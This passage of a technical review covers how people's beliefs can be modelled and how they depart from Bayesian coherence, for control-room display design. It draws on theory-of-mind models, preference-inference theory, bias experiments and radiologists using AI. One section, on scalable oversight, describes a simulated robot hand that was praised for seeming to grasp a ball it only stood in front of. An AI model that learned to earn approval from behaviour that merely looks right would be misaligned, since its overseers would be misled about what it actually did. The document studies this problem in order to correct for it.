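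Six years later, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reported a fuller study with a less favourable comparison. Across 73 scenarios, the model's inferences correlated with people's answers at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simple formula that used only the direction of the student's movement, with weights fitted to people's answers, did worse on desires, at 0.62, but reached 0.77 on beliefs. The elaborate model was therefore hardly better than the simple formula at inferring beliefs in this task. The study also left out five scenarios in which no combination of beliefs and desires made the path sensible, and an operator in a crisis may well take actions like that.

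In the second experiment, participants watched someone look for their favourite food cart and had to infer from the person's movements where each cart was, without seeing the carts themselves. The elaborate model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, against 0.61 for the movement formula. A display manager could use the same kind of inference. If an operator halts a burn while every reading is normal, they may have heard something from a colleague that is not in the computer's data.

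Later work extended the model. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), people watched a character solve a puzzle with locked doors and hidden keys, then judged statements about what the character believed. A model that inferred goals, beliefs and plans together matched their judgements better than one that left out the character's plans. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) lets a character's starting belief depend on the true state of the world, which seems right for operators because they rarely start from a random guess.

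All these experiments judge the model's accuracy against what onlookers think a character believes. The characters are animations and have no beliefs to check, so the model's inferences could match the onlookers' judgments and both could be wrong about a real person.

### Sound reasoning from a faulty memory

The student in the food-truck model never forgets a truck. By contrast, *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models someone who reasons well but whose memories decay. In its example, a person looks for a lost phone in seemingly irrelevant places. The search makes sense given what the person remembers, even though the memory is wrong.

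A test of this idea uses a simulated T-shaped maze. The agent starts in a hallway and sees only the squares around it. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, which the agent has to remember before walking to the arm of the T with the matching object. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of being lost. The agent applies Bayes' rule to its remaining memories as if they were accurate, and chooses its next move from the resulting belief.

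When the chance of forgetting at each step is θ = 0.4, a single sighting has only a 0.6³ ≈ 0.22 chance of being remembered for three steps, so looking several times is worthwhile, and agents trained at that rate did so. At 0.7, agents walked back to check the room again after forgetting what was in it. At 1, they guessed without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory would wrongly judge the repeated looks pointless, because they are useful only to an agent that forgets.

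To infer θ from behaviour, Zhu and colleagues used a nested particle filter. A particle is one guess about something hidden, with a weight that shows how well the guess has done so far. The outer particles are guesses about the person's forgetting rate. Each outer particle has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses about what a person with that rate remembers now. The filter works as follows:

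1. Start with a range of forgetting rates, all equally weighted, and a set of simulated memories for each.
2. Add the person's latest observation to every simulated memory, then delete sightings at random at that set's forgetting rate.
3. Calculate the belief that each simulated memory supports.
4. Calculate how likely someone with that belief and forgetting rate would be to take the action the person actually took.
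5. Multiply the weight of each simulated memory by that likelihood, and the weight of each forgetting rate by the weighted average likelihood across its memories.
6. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2 when the person acts again.

A reduced example with invented numbers shows one update. Only two forgetting rates are possible, 0.1 and 0.7, and they are equally likely. One step after seeing the ball, the person turns back toward the room. Someone who has forgotten the ball does this with probability 0.9, and someone who remembers it does so with probability 0.1. The likelihood of turning back is then:

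rate 0.1: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

rate 0.7: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

After rescaling, the higher rate has a probability of 0.66 / 0.84 = 0.79. The same update gives a probability of 0.86 that the person has forgotten the ball. The filter therefore estimates both a lasting trait and a momentary state of mind from the same action. In a control room, the trait could guide training and the state could guide the next display.

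Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated users with eleven forgetting rates from 0 to 1. They measured error as the distance between the filter's average estimate of θ and the true value. The error was 90% lower after 45 steps than after the first step, and 95% lower after 78. After 100 steps it was 0.0087. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the filter at first distinguished poorly between 0.4 and 0.6, because users with either rate often behave alike.

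It is unclear how erratic these simulated users were, because the main text and the appendix describe τ in opposite ways. The main text makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(τ × value) and calls τ an inverse temperature, so a higher τ means more predictable choices. The appendix calls τ a temperature and describes higher values as more random. The main results use τ = 3. If one action is worth 0.1 more than another, the main text's formula makes it 1.35 times as likely, while dividing by τ would make it only 1.03 times as likely. The filter learned more slowly at τ = 10, which the appendix attributes to random behaviour. That supports the appendix's reading but does not prove it, since a filter that assigns almost no probability to mistakes can also discard the right guess after one surprising action.

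A larger limitation is that every user was simulated with the same kind of model that the filter used to interpret them. The filter was given the maze, the users' goal, how forgetting worked and everything each user saw, and had to infer only the forgetting rate and the contents of memory. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can recover the forgetting rate when its assumptions are true. Besides forgetting things, real operators confuse one gauge with another or remember a value as higher than it was, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

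An assistant then used the filter's estimates to choose whether to do nothing, remind the user of an earlier observation at a small penalty, or recommend a move at a larger one. It learned to leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or less. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and recommendations, often just before the turn at the top of the maze. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on recommendations, because these users would probably forget a reminder at once.

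This pattern of help is sensible, but it depends on how the simulated users responded. They always believed a reminder, and they followed a recommendation only when they were sufficiently unsure what to do. Those rules are an action model that Zhu and colleagues chose without fitting it to people. They reported what help the assistant gave and when, but not how much more often users reached the right arm with its help. Assistive state estimation, a related approach, uses a model of someone's beliefs to change what that person sees.

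### False belief, unusual preference or slip

The filter could attribute odd behaviour to forgetting because it had been given what the user wanted. Without that information, very different explanations can fit the same action. An operator who halts the burn in the leak case may have missed the trend and put the probability of a leak at 0.60. Another may have read everything correctly and put the probability at 0.11, but give continuing with a leak a utility of −300 instead of the gold-standard model's 0. For this operator, halting has an expected utility of 62.2 and continuing has 55.6. A third operator may have the same probabilities and utilities as the model but press the wrong button.

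A little algebra shows why the first two are hard to tell apart. With a leak, halting is better than continuing by 80 points. With a sensor fault, it is worse by 40. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore halts when

odds of a leak × 80 > 40

An operator who gives a leak five times the odds makes the same choice as one who cares five times as much about the 80 points. The halt shows only that the odds, multiplied by how much the operator cares about those points, are high enough for the operator to halt.

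In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divided a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They proved that even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because some planner would turn it into exactly those actions. More observations therefore cannot narrow down what the person wants.

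Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simple explanations does not avoid the proof's conclusion, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, for its own sake, and is perfectly rational. A third is that they want the opposite and are perfectly irrational. Each takes only slightly longer to describe than the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation probably takes longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. They stated this last claim as a conjecture and supported it with informal arguments.

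Simplicity provably cannot distinguish a sensible explanation of an operator's behaviour from one that reverses both the operator's goals and the way the operator plans to achieve them. For example, a flight controller's actions could be explained as wanting to save the Shuttle and planning well, or as wanting to destroy it and planning so badly that they keep saving it. The second explanation is about as simple as the first and predicts every action equally well.

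They add what they call normative assumptions about the person's wants or rationality, which observation alone cannot justify. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The methods in this section rely on such assumptions too. Bayesian theory of mind assumes efficient planning and sensible updating, while Zhu and colleagues fixed the reward and how memory fails. Many other methods assume that people are rational apart from random noise. That helps with slips, but such methods can mistake a consistent error for a preference. For example, a trainee who halts burns because they misread every oscillating trend would appear to like halting burns.

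For Mission Control, the most natural assumption is that operators share the utilities in the gold-standard model. This is more plausible than it would be for strangers, because the Vista team got those utilities by surveying the flight controllers. If the assumption holds, a halt means that the operator puts the probability of a leak above one third, unless the halt was a slip. Researchers could test the assumption in simulators by telling operators what is wrong and watching what they do, so that false beliefs cannot explain their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point with a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want him to win and think his cards are better. Watching how she plays when she knows his cards would help to show which, though interpreting her choices would still require assumptions about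 her.

The theorem is also less damaging to display design than to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of how an AI system could learn what people want in order to pursue it. EVDI uses the gold-standard model to score the results, so the display manager only has to predict actions. If it could already predict what the operator would do with every possible display, the reasons for those actions would not matter. In practice it has data on the operator's actions with only a few displays, and different explanations of those actions lead to different predictions for new displays. Highlighting the trend should change the decision of an operator who missed it, but should have little effect on one who understood it and dreads a leak. A request for confirmation is more useful to an operator who pressed the wrong button.

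### A rating is also an action

Operators and trainees sometimes rate a system instead of operating it, and their ratings, like their actions, depend on what they believe about it. The pilots in the study by Cohen, Tolcott and McIntyre, for example, rated display features according to what they thought each feature did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies this problem for AI systems that learn from people's ratings. In one of its examples, taken from an earlier experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they praised the system for putting the hand there.

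Lang and Forré proposed crediting the praise to the behaviour the evaluator believed had happened. A learning system given the evaluator's belief that the hand had grasped the ball can treat the praise as evidence that grasping is good. Lang and Forré assume that they know the person's beliefs and infer what the person wants, which is the reverse of the approach of Zhu and colleagues.

In their model, an evaluator thinks in terms of features and gives each one a value. The rating is the sum of those values, each multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. Suppose there are two features, reaching the ball and gripping it, and an evaluator watches a clip in which the hand reaches the ball without gripping it. The camera angle makes it look like a grip, so the evaluator gives it 10:

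value of reaching + value of gripping = 10

The learning system can now determine the sum, but not how to divide it between reaching and gripping. Reaching could be worth 10 and gripping 0, or the reverse. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the remaining differences between the possible answers.

A second clip from a better angle resolves the ambiguity. The evaluator sees the hand reach the ball without gripping it and rates the clip 2, so reaching is worth 2 and gripping is worth 8. The system can also correct the first rating from 10 to 2, because the hand in that clip only reached the ball. A belief model is complete when no ambiguity remains. This requires the evaluator's beliefs to vary enough between clips to separate the features, but the evaluator does not have to be right about every clip.

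Lang and Forré give a similar example with computer code. If an evaluator never notices a security flaw in any program, the ratings contain no information about how bad such flaws are, and a learning system might even conclude that they are good. Adding one program in which the evaluator notices the flaw fixes this, even if they still miss it in others.

So far the system has been given the exact features the evaluator uses, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré asked when a different set of features would also work. Suppose engineers record whether the hand reaches the ball, whether its left finger touches the ball and whether its right finger does. If the evaluator's idea of a grip is the average of the two touches, the engineers' features can express anything the evaluator might value, provided they also represent what the evaluator believes about each clip. Lang and Forré say that such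 a model "covers" the evaluator's model.

The extra detail can bring back ambiguity. The system can infer from the two clips that the touches are worth 8 together, but not how much each is worth, so it could not score a clip in which only one finger touches the ball. A third clip, which the evaluator believes shows only the left finger touching, would remove the ambiguity. The evaluator would give it 6, with 2 for reaching and 4 for half a grip. Lang and Forré proved that a covering model with no ambiguity left leads to the same values as the evaluator's true model, so engineers could use such a model without learning how the evaluator thinks.

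Their work is theoretical and they did not test it on people. The proofs also assume that ratings are exact and that each feature contributes separately to the total. A real evaluator might care about smooth movement only if the hand grips the ball. To find a covering model in practice, they suggested using the internal features of a large AI model. A second version of that model would represent the evaluator's beliefs, and would have to miss the same things the evaluator misses. They considered prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator or using a copy from earlier in its training, but called this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can imitate a person's mistaken answer while its internal features still represent the truth, and the system would then again attribute the praise to the wrong behaviour.

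## What coherence requires, and how people's beliefs depart from it

The belief models described so far allow for operators who overlook, misread or forget a plot. Almost all of these models still assume that the operator combines the remaining evidence by Bayes' rule.

An operator combines beliefs in two steps. She first combines a low reading with a trend plot to judge how probable a leak is, and then combines that probability with the value of each outcome to decide whether to halt the burn. Horvitz and Barry warned that users may not combine their beliefs coherently when they asked how to turn probabilities of faults into probabilities of actions. They had already assumed an accurate belief model, so their warning concerns the second step. People do choose incoherently even when they are given the probabilities, as the economist Maurice Allais showed with a pair of gambles. But people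 may also be incoherent in the first step, for which Horvitz and Barry relied on pruned Bayesian networks. Psychologists and economists have tested that step in the laboratory since the 1960s.

### The rules and the argument for them

Coherent beliefs obey three rules:

- No probability is below 0.
- Anything certain to be true has a probability of 1.
- If two things cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

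Other rules follow from these. For example, every leak either comes from a cracked valve or does not, so the probability of a leak is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. A leak from a cracked valve therefore cannot be more probable than a leak.

The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is p(H and E) / p(E). Writing this out for H and for "not H" and dividing one by the other cancels p(E), which leaves Bayes' rule in the odds form used for the leaking tank:

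p(H|E) / p(not H|E) = p(H) / p(not H) × p(E|H) / p(E|not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. When a second item e arrives, its likelihood ratio has to take the first item into account:

p(e|H and E) / p(e|not H and E)

If e merely repeats E, both of these probabilities are 1 and the operator's belief should not move.

The best-known argument for obeying the rules is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed between the world wars. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an operator knows that either the tank is leaking or the sensor is faulty, and not both, but gives each a probability of 0.6. The argument has four premises:

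1. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.6 considers $6 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if the claim is true. The operator would therefore pay $6 for a ticket on the leak and $6 for a ticket on the sensor fault.
2. Someone who considers each of several bets fair also considers the whole set fair. The operator would pay $12 for both tickets.
3. If a person's probabilities break the rules, some set of bets that the person considers fair is certain to lose. Here exactly one ticket will pay, so the operator spends $12 to receive $10.
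4. Beliefs that make a certain loss look fair are irrational.

Premise 3 is a mathematical theorem. Its converse is also a theorem, so nobody can construct such a set of bets against coherent beliefs.

A similar argument supports Bayes' rule as a way of changing one's mind. Suppose leaks produce a low reading 60% of the time and sensor faults produce one 10% of the time, which gives the likelihood ratio of 6 used earlier. With a prior of 0.2 for a leak, the probability of a low reading is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20, and the probability of a leak after a low reading is 0.60. The operator accepts all this in advance, but will in fact jump to 0.90 on seeing the reading. A bookmaker who knows this can proceed as follows:

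- Before the reading, the bookmaker pays the operator $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the tank is leaking. They agree to cancel the deal if the reading is not low.
- The bookmaker also sells the operator, for $6, a ticket that pays $30 if the reading is low.
- If the reading is low, the bookmaker sells the first ticket back for $90, which the operator now considers fair.

If the reading is low, the operator loses $30 on the first ticket and gains $24 on the second, for a net loss of $6. If it is not low, the operator also loses $6.

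The main objection is that these arguments show a fault in a person's bets, not in their beliefs. An operator might refuse to gamble, or notice what the bookmaker is doing and decline the second ticket. Defenders reply that the bets only reveal an existing inconsistency, since the operator has valued a certain $10 at $12. But that reply depends on premise 2, that the fair price of a package is the sum of the fair prices of its parts. Critics consider that premise too close to the addition rule the argument is supposed to justify.

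Another argument for coherence is based on how far beliefs are from the truth, rather than on betting. If the tank is leaking, the operator who gives both possibilities a probability of 0.6 has a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Someone who gave each 0.5 would have an error of 0.50. The figures are the same if the sensor is faulty, so the coherent beliefs are closer to the truth either way. This result also generalises, provided one accepts squared error or a similar measure of inaccuracy.

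### Why a pruned network is always coherent

A Bayesian network calculates the probability of any complete state of affairs by multiplying one entry from each of its tables. For the leak example:

p(leak and low and oscillating) = p(leak) × p(low|leak) × p(oscillating|leak)

No entry is negative and each row of a table adds up to 1, so the probabilities of all the complete states also add up to 1. Each of the network's beliefs is a sum of these probabilities, or one such sum divided by another, so its beliefs obey the rules of probability whatever valid numbers the trainer enters. A trainer can build a network to represent the belief that tanks leak in waves, but the network can't give a leak from a cracked valve a higher probability than a leak of any kind.

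A network given false numbers can imitate some kinds of incoherence, but only for particular screens. A trainee might know that leaks cause only 20% of such problems but ignore this once a reading comes in. If a trainer gave the network a prior of 0.5 for a leak, it would respond to a low reading as the trainee does. But with a blank screen, the network would put the probability of a leak at 0.5 and predict that the trainee would halt the burn, while the trainee would put it at 0.2 and continue.

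### Conjunctions and base rates

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. That can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Vista could display the probability that some sensor had failed or the probability that a specific sensor had failed. An operator prone to this fallacy might find the specific failure more believable because it makes a better story.

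Some critics think that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer breaks no rule. Asking for counts instead of percentages also changes people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group.

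Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to the prior probability. In a well-known problem by the same two psychologists, a cab was involved in a hit-and-run in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab was blue. The odds that the cab was blue are 15/85 × 80/20 = 0.71, which is a probability of 0.41, but the typical answer was 0.80. In the leak example, an operator who ignored the base rate entirely would treat the low reading's likelihood ratio of 6 as the odds of a leak, and put the probability of a leak at 0.86 instead of 0.60.

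Much of this error can disappear when people see counts, called "natural frequencies", instead of percentages. In the leak problem, of 100 burns with a problem, 20 have a leak and 80 have a faulty sensor. The reading is low in 12 of the burns with a leak and 8 of those with a faulty sensor, so it is easy to see that 12 of the 20 low readings come from leaks. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that this format raised the share of correct Bayesian answers from 16% to 46%. A 2017 meta-analysis found a similar improvement, from about 4% to 24%, so most people still got such problems wrong even with counts.

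Higher stakes seem to help less. *Cognitive Biases* describes experiments with 1,236 college students in Nairobi that tested for base-rate neglect and three other biases. The largest payments were worth more than a month's income. Students who could earn them spent 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved little or not at all.

The size of the bias varies enormously between tasks. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, measured it with an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. In odds form it is

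posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^γ

A Bayesian has α = 1 and γ = 1. An α below 1 means base-rate neglect, and a γ below 1 means reacting too little to the evidence. In one experiment with 500 people, a computer picked one of two, three or four decks of cards, so that a particular deck had a prior probability of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The overall estimate of α was 0.98. Using that value instead of 1 in the leak example would change the answer from 0.60 to 0.61.

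By contrast, Enke and Zimmermann, in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that people ignored the base rate almost completely. They told 48 people that a computer would draw a hidden number from a bell curve centred on 0, and then gave them four noisy estimates of it. Because the curve was as wide as the error in a single estimate, the best guess was four fifths of the average estimate. In one round the estimates averaged 1,373.75, so people should have answered 1,099, but the median answer was 1,373.35. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that anyone can count decks, while few people know what to do with a bell curve. If so, operators might show much less of this bias when the control room presents the base rate of leaks as a count of past burns.

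### The order of the evidence

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so a coherent operator ends up at 0.11 whether the low reading or the trend plot comes first. People's estimates often depend on the order. In a 1998 study by George Bergus and colleagues, two groups of physicians estimated the probability that a patient had a urinary tract infection, both starting at about 67%. One group got the history and physical examination first, which raised its average estimate to 78%, and then the laboratory results, which lowered it to 51%. The other group got the laboratory results first, and its average fell to 44%, then rose to 59% after the history and examination. Both groups ended with the same information, but each gave more weight to what it had read last.

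Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn reviewed many such experiments in 1992 and found that the latest evidence usually has more influence when people report a belief after every item, while early evidence can have more influence when people report only once, at the end. An operator who may have to act at any moment is probably closer to the first situation. But favouring recent readings can be correct, because a tank that was sound a minute ago may be leaking now. To find a true order effect, researchers therefore need evidence about something that stays the same, like the patient's infection.

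People can infer too much from a run of similar evidence. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) had people estimate the percentage of red balls in an urn picked from 99 urns with different mixtures. Participants reported how likely they considered each range of percentages after seeing one sequence of draws, and again after a second. The most common individual bias was the hot-hand fallacy, which here means inferring too much from a series of draws that ends in a run of one colour. In a control room, three low readings in a row might alarm an operator more than the same three scattered among normal ones, even if the order is irrelevant.

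### Weak, strong and irrelevant evidence

People also misjudge how much a single piece of evidence should change their beliefs. Researchers long thought that people mainly underinfer, meaning they change their beliefs too little. Augenblick and colleagues noticed that the standard experiments included almost no weak evidence. A survey of the field covered 21 papers that used simple signals with two possible values, and in all of them each signal was right at least 60% of the time.

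To fill the gap, they told 500 people that a computer had picked either a green or a purple deck with equal probability. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds. Each person saw the suit of one card from the chosen deck and estimated the probability of each deck. The researchers varied the mixtures so that the card could be a very weak clue or a very strong one. Augenblick and colleagues set out the results most clearly in an earlier draft:

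| How often the signal is right | Likelihood ratio | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3/5 of the time | Below 1.5 | Changed their beliefs too much |
| Between 3/5 and 2/3 | 1.5 to 2 | No clear error |
| At least 2/3 of the time | 2 or more | Changed their beliefs too little |

People treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were, and very strong signals as about two thirds as strong. The curve that best fitted the data was

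perceived strength = 0.88 × strength^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. According to this curve, a person would treat the low pressure reading, with its likelihood ratio of 6, as if the ratio were 3.9. Belief in a leak would rise to 0.50 instead of 0.60.

Weak evidence could do more harm in a control room because operators see so much of it. If five minor fluctuations each have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for a leak, together they should raise the probability of a leak from 0.20 to 0.29, which is below the one-third threshold for halting the burn. An operator who follows the curve treats each ratio as 1.16, reaches 0.34 and halts. This calculation may exaggerate the danger, because Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react less to several signals than to one signal of the same total strength.

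The pattern also appears outside card games. The researchers asked 500 basketball fans to predict the winner of a game as events unfolded. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to them in the fourth.

Gonzalez-Fernandez casts some doubt on overinference as a separate bias. In a model that allowed only for base-rate neglect and misjudged evidence, people overinferred on average. When the model also allowed for runs, preferred outcomes and other influences, the average overinference disappeared and only base-rate neglect remained. In the card task, unlike the urn task, each person saw only one card and so could not see a run. The doubt therefore applies more to operators, who watch long sequences of readings, than to the card experiment.

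Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should have no effect on beliefs. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, tested this with a story about thefts in a small town and two suspects. In each of ten rounds, there was a 45% chance of a clue against the thief, a 30% chance of a clue against the innocent suspect and a 25% chance of a clue that mentioned neither. Participants knew these probabilities, but the irrelevant clues still moved their beliefs back toward 0.5, as if cancelling some of the earlier evidence. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people treated an irrelevant clue as informative about 12% of the time. The effect was weaker when the task used coloured balls instead of a story. It disappeared when participants saw a message saying there was no new information instead of an irrelevant clue.

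Irrelevant readings may therefore harm decisions as well as take time to read. An operator who has correctly reached a probability of 0.11 could drift back toward 0.5 as the screen fills with readings unrelated to the leak, and would start to favour halting once that probability passed one third. EVRI does not include this harm, and EVDI includes it only if the model of the operator includes the drift.

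### Choosing one explanation and dropping the rest

People are sometimes unsure how the evidence came about. For instance, an engineer might have two theories about how a gauge behaves, and the same reading might mean something different under each. A coherent engineer would keep both theories and weight each by how well it explains the reading.

Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, tested whether people do this. They told 300 participants that one of two robots, picked at random, had filled two bags with coloured balls. In one of the problems, the robots' plans were as follows:

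| | Bag A | Bag B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 purple, 5 orange | 3 purple, 3 orange |
| Robot 2 | 5 purple, 1 orange | 1 purple, 5 orange |

The computer then picked a bag at random and drew a ball from it. Suppose the ball is purple. The probability that it came from bag A is 1/4, or 25%, if Robot 1 filled the bags, and 5/6, or 83%, if Robot 2 filled them. The screen displayed both figures, so participants only had to combine them.

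Purple balls make up 4 of the 12 in Robot 1's plan and 6 of the 12 in Robot 2's, so a purple ball makes Robot 2 more likely, with a probability of 0.6 against 0.4 for Robot 1. The correct answer is therefore 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 83% = 60%. Someone who considers only the theory that best fits the ball, Robot 2, answers 83%.

An orange ball fits Robot 1's plan better, and under that plan the probability of bag A is 63%, but the correct probability is 43%. Someone who always adopts the better-fitting theory therefore becomes more confident in bag A whichever ball appears. This is incoherent, because if every possible result would raise their confidence, it should have been higher to begin with.

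Across seven such problems, 33% of answers were within two percentage points of the better-fitting theory's prediction. Another 18% gave the two theories equal weight, as if the ball were no evidence about which robot had filled the bags. In 12% of answers, people seemed to have picked the worse-fitting theory, and only 8% were close to the Bayesian answer. In half of the cases where the same person saw both colours for the same pair of robots, their beliefs moved in the same direction both times.

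This experiment also shows that natural frequencies alone are not always enough to lead people to the correct answer. Participants could have found it by counting, because 6 of the 10 purple balls in the table are in bag A. All the balls were on the screen, but few people gave an answer that matched the count. In a follow-up experiment, a third robot's prediction was the Bayesian answer, but most often people still adopted the best-fitting theory.

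Few individuals were close to the correct answer, but the average answer was within about five points of it. An average belief would therefore be a poor guide to what people do, as it would be for the operator who may or may not have looked at the trend plot.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two panels at the operator's station both show low pressure, and both get their reading from the same transducer, the device that converts pressure into an electrical signal. The second panel adds nothing. The odds of a leak should stay at 1.5, a probability of 0.60. An operator who treats the panels as independent multiplies by 6 again:

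odds of a leak = 1.5 × 6 = 9, which is a probability of 0.90

This is correlation neglect, and it could produce the jump to 0.90 that cost the operator $6 in the betting example. The operator should halt at either 0.60 or 0.90, so the error does not affect the first decision. It does harm later, when the oscillating trend appears and should change the operator's mind. The table compares operators who have the same facts and utilities but combine the evidence differently.

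| How the operator combines evidence | After the low reading | After the trend as well | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 0.60 | 0.11 | Continue |
| Underinfers, following the curve above | 0.50 | 0.15 | Continue |
| Ignores the base rate | 0.86 | 0.33 | Either |
| Counts the low reading twice | 0.90 | 0.43 | Halt |

The operator who double-counts ends up at 0.43, the same value as the trainee who only half understood the trend plot. Explaining the plot again would help the trainee but not the operator, who already understands it.

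A pruned network can represent a trainee who does not know about the shared transducer, but not an operator who knows about it and counts the reading twice anyway. The main experiment on correlation neglect suggests that such people are common.

Enke and Zimmermann described that experiment in a 2013 draft. Participants estimated a hidden number from four computers' noisy estimates of it. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. A control group saw those four numbers. The other group saw computer A's estimate of 12 directly, but three intermediaries each averaged one of the other estimates with A's and reported the result, so this group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

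Anyone who knows computer A's estimate can undo the averaging. For example, 2 × 10.5 − 12 recovers the 9. Someone who simply averages the four numbers on the screen gets 9.88, because the 12 is counted four times. The median answer was 7.95 in the control group and 9.2 in the other. In all ten rounds, the second group's median fell between the correct answer and the simple average of the numbers on the screen, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant in nine.

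The instructions explained the averaging, and everyone had to calculate some of the intermediaries' reports in a test before starting, so missing information does not explain participants' errors. In the published data, Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 for a correct answer to 1 for complete neglect. The median score was 0.68 for the 47 people with overlapping evidence and 0.05 for the 47 in the control group. People differed a great deal, however. A statistical model that sorted them into two groups classed 17% as nearly rational and put the other 83% in a group with an average score of 0.79.

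Neither raising the top prize from 10 to 30 euros nor experience in a market made a difference. In the market, 144 people with overlapping evidence traded assets whose value was the hidden number. They learned the true value after each round, but their median score was still 0.69.

Simplifying the problem made much more difference, reducing the median score to zero. The published version of *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* adds that directing people's attention to the overlap and the original estimates had a large effect on their answers, and that most participants had the necessary mathematical skills. Most operators may therefore be able to handle two neighbouring panels that share one transducer, but a screen with twenty readings that share a few power supplies is more like the original experiment. Radiologists face a similar problem when an AI program bases its estimate on an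 X-ray they have already read.

The opposite mistake is to overlook evidence because it is absent from the screen. Suppose the software displays a trend plot only when the trend oscillates. A missing plot then means the trend is smooth, which makes a leak more likely, so a coherent operator who knows the rule would raise their estimate of the probability of a leak. Enke (2020) found that many people instead based their estimates only on the information in front of them, and the signals they had not seen apparently never came to mind.

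## How experts combine a machine's estimate with their own evidence

Vista displayed its diagnosis next to the readings it came from, so an engineer could count a low pressure reading twice, once at the gauge and again as part of the diagnosis. In the invented leak case, suppose the operator has seen the low reading, which puts the probability of a leak at 0.60, but has not looked at the trend plot. The software displays an estimate of 0.11, based on both. Because that estimate already includes all the operator's evidence, the operator should adopt it unchanged.

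An operator who treats the estimate as an independent second opinion will not do that. Before any readings, the odds of a leak were 1 to 4, and the software's estimate puts them at 1 to 8. Taken alone, the estimate therefore looks like evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/2:

odds of a leak = 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.43

This is above the one-third threshold, so counting the low reading twice leads the operator to halt a burn that should continue. An operator can also make the opposite mistake of giving the software too little weight, and radiologists seem to make both mistakes.

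### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition. It had no access to the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

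For each condition, the radiologists used a slider labelled from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely" to give the probability that the patient had it, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. If the specialists' average was above 0.5, the condition counted as present, and a radiologist who had reported 0.7 had an error of 0.3.

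The main analysis covered two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their answers were 18.3% closer to the AI's, but their average error, about 0.22, did not change significantly. The clinical history reduced that error by 4.0%. Radiologists took 4% longer per patient with the AI. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

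The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the condition was absent. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, measured the same radiologists' yes-or-no accuracy on 15 conditions and again found little average change, from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it.

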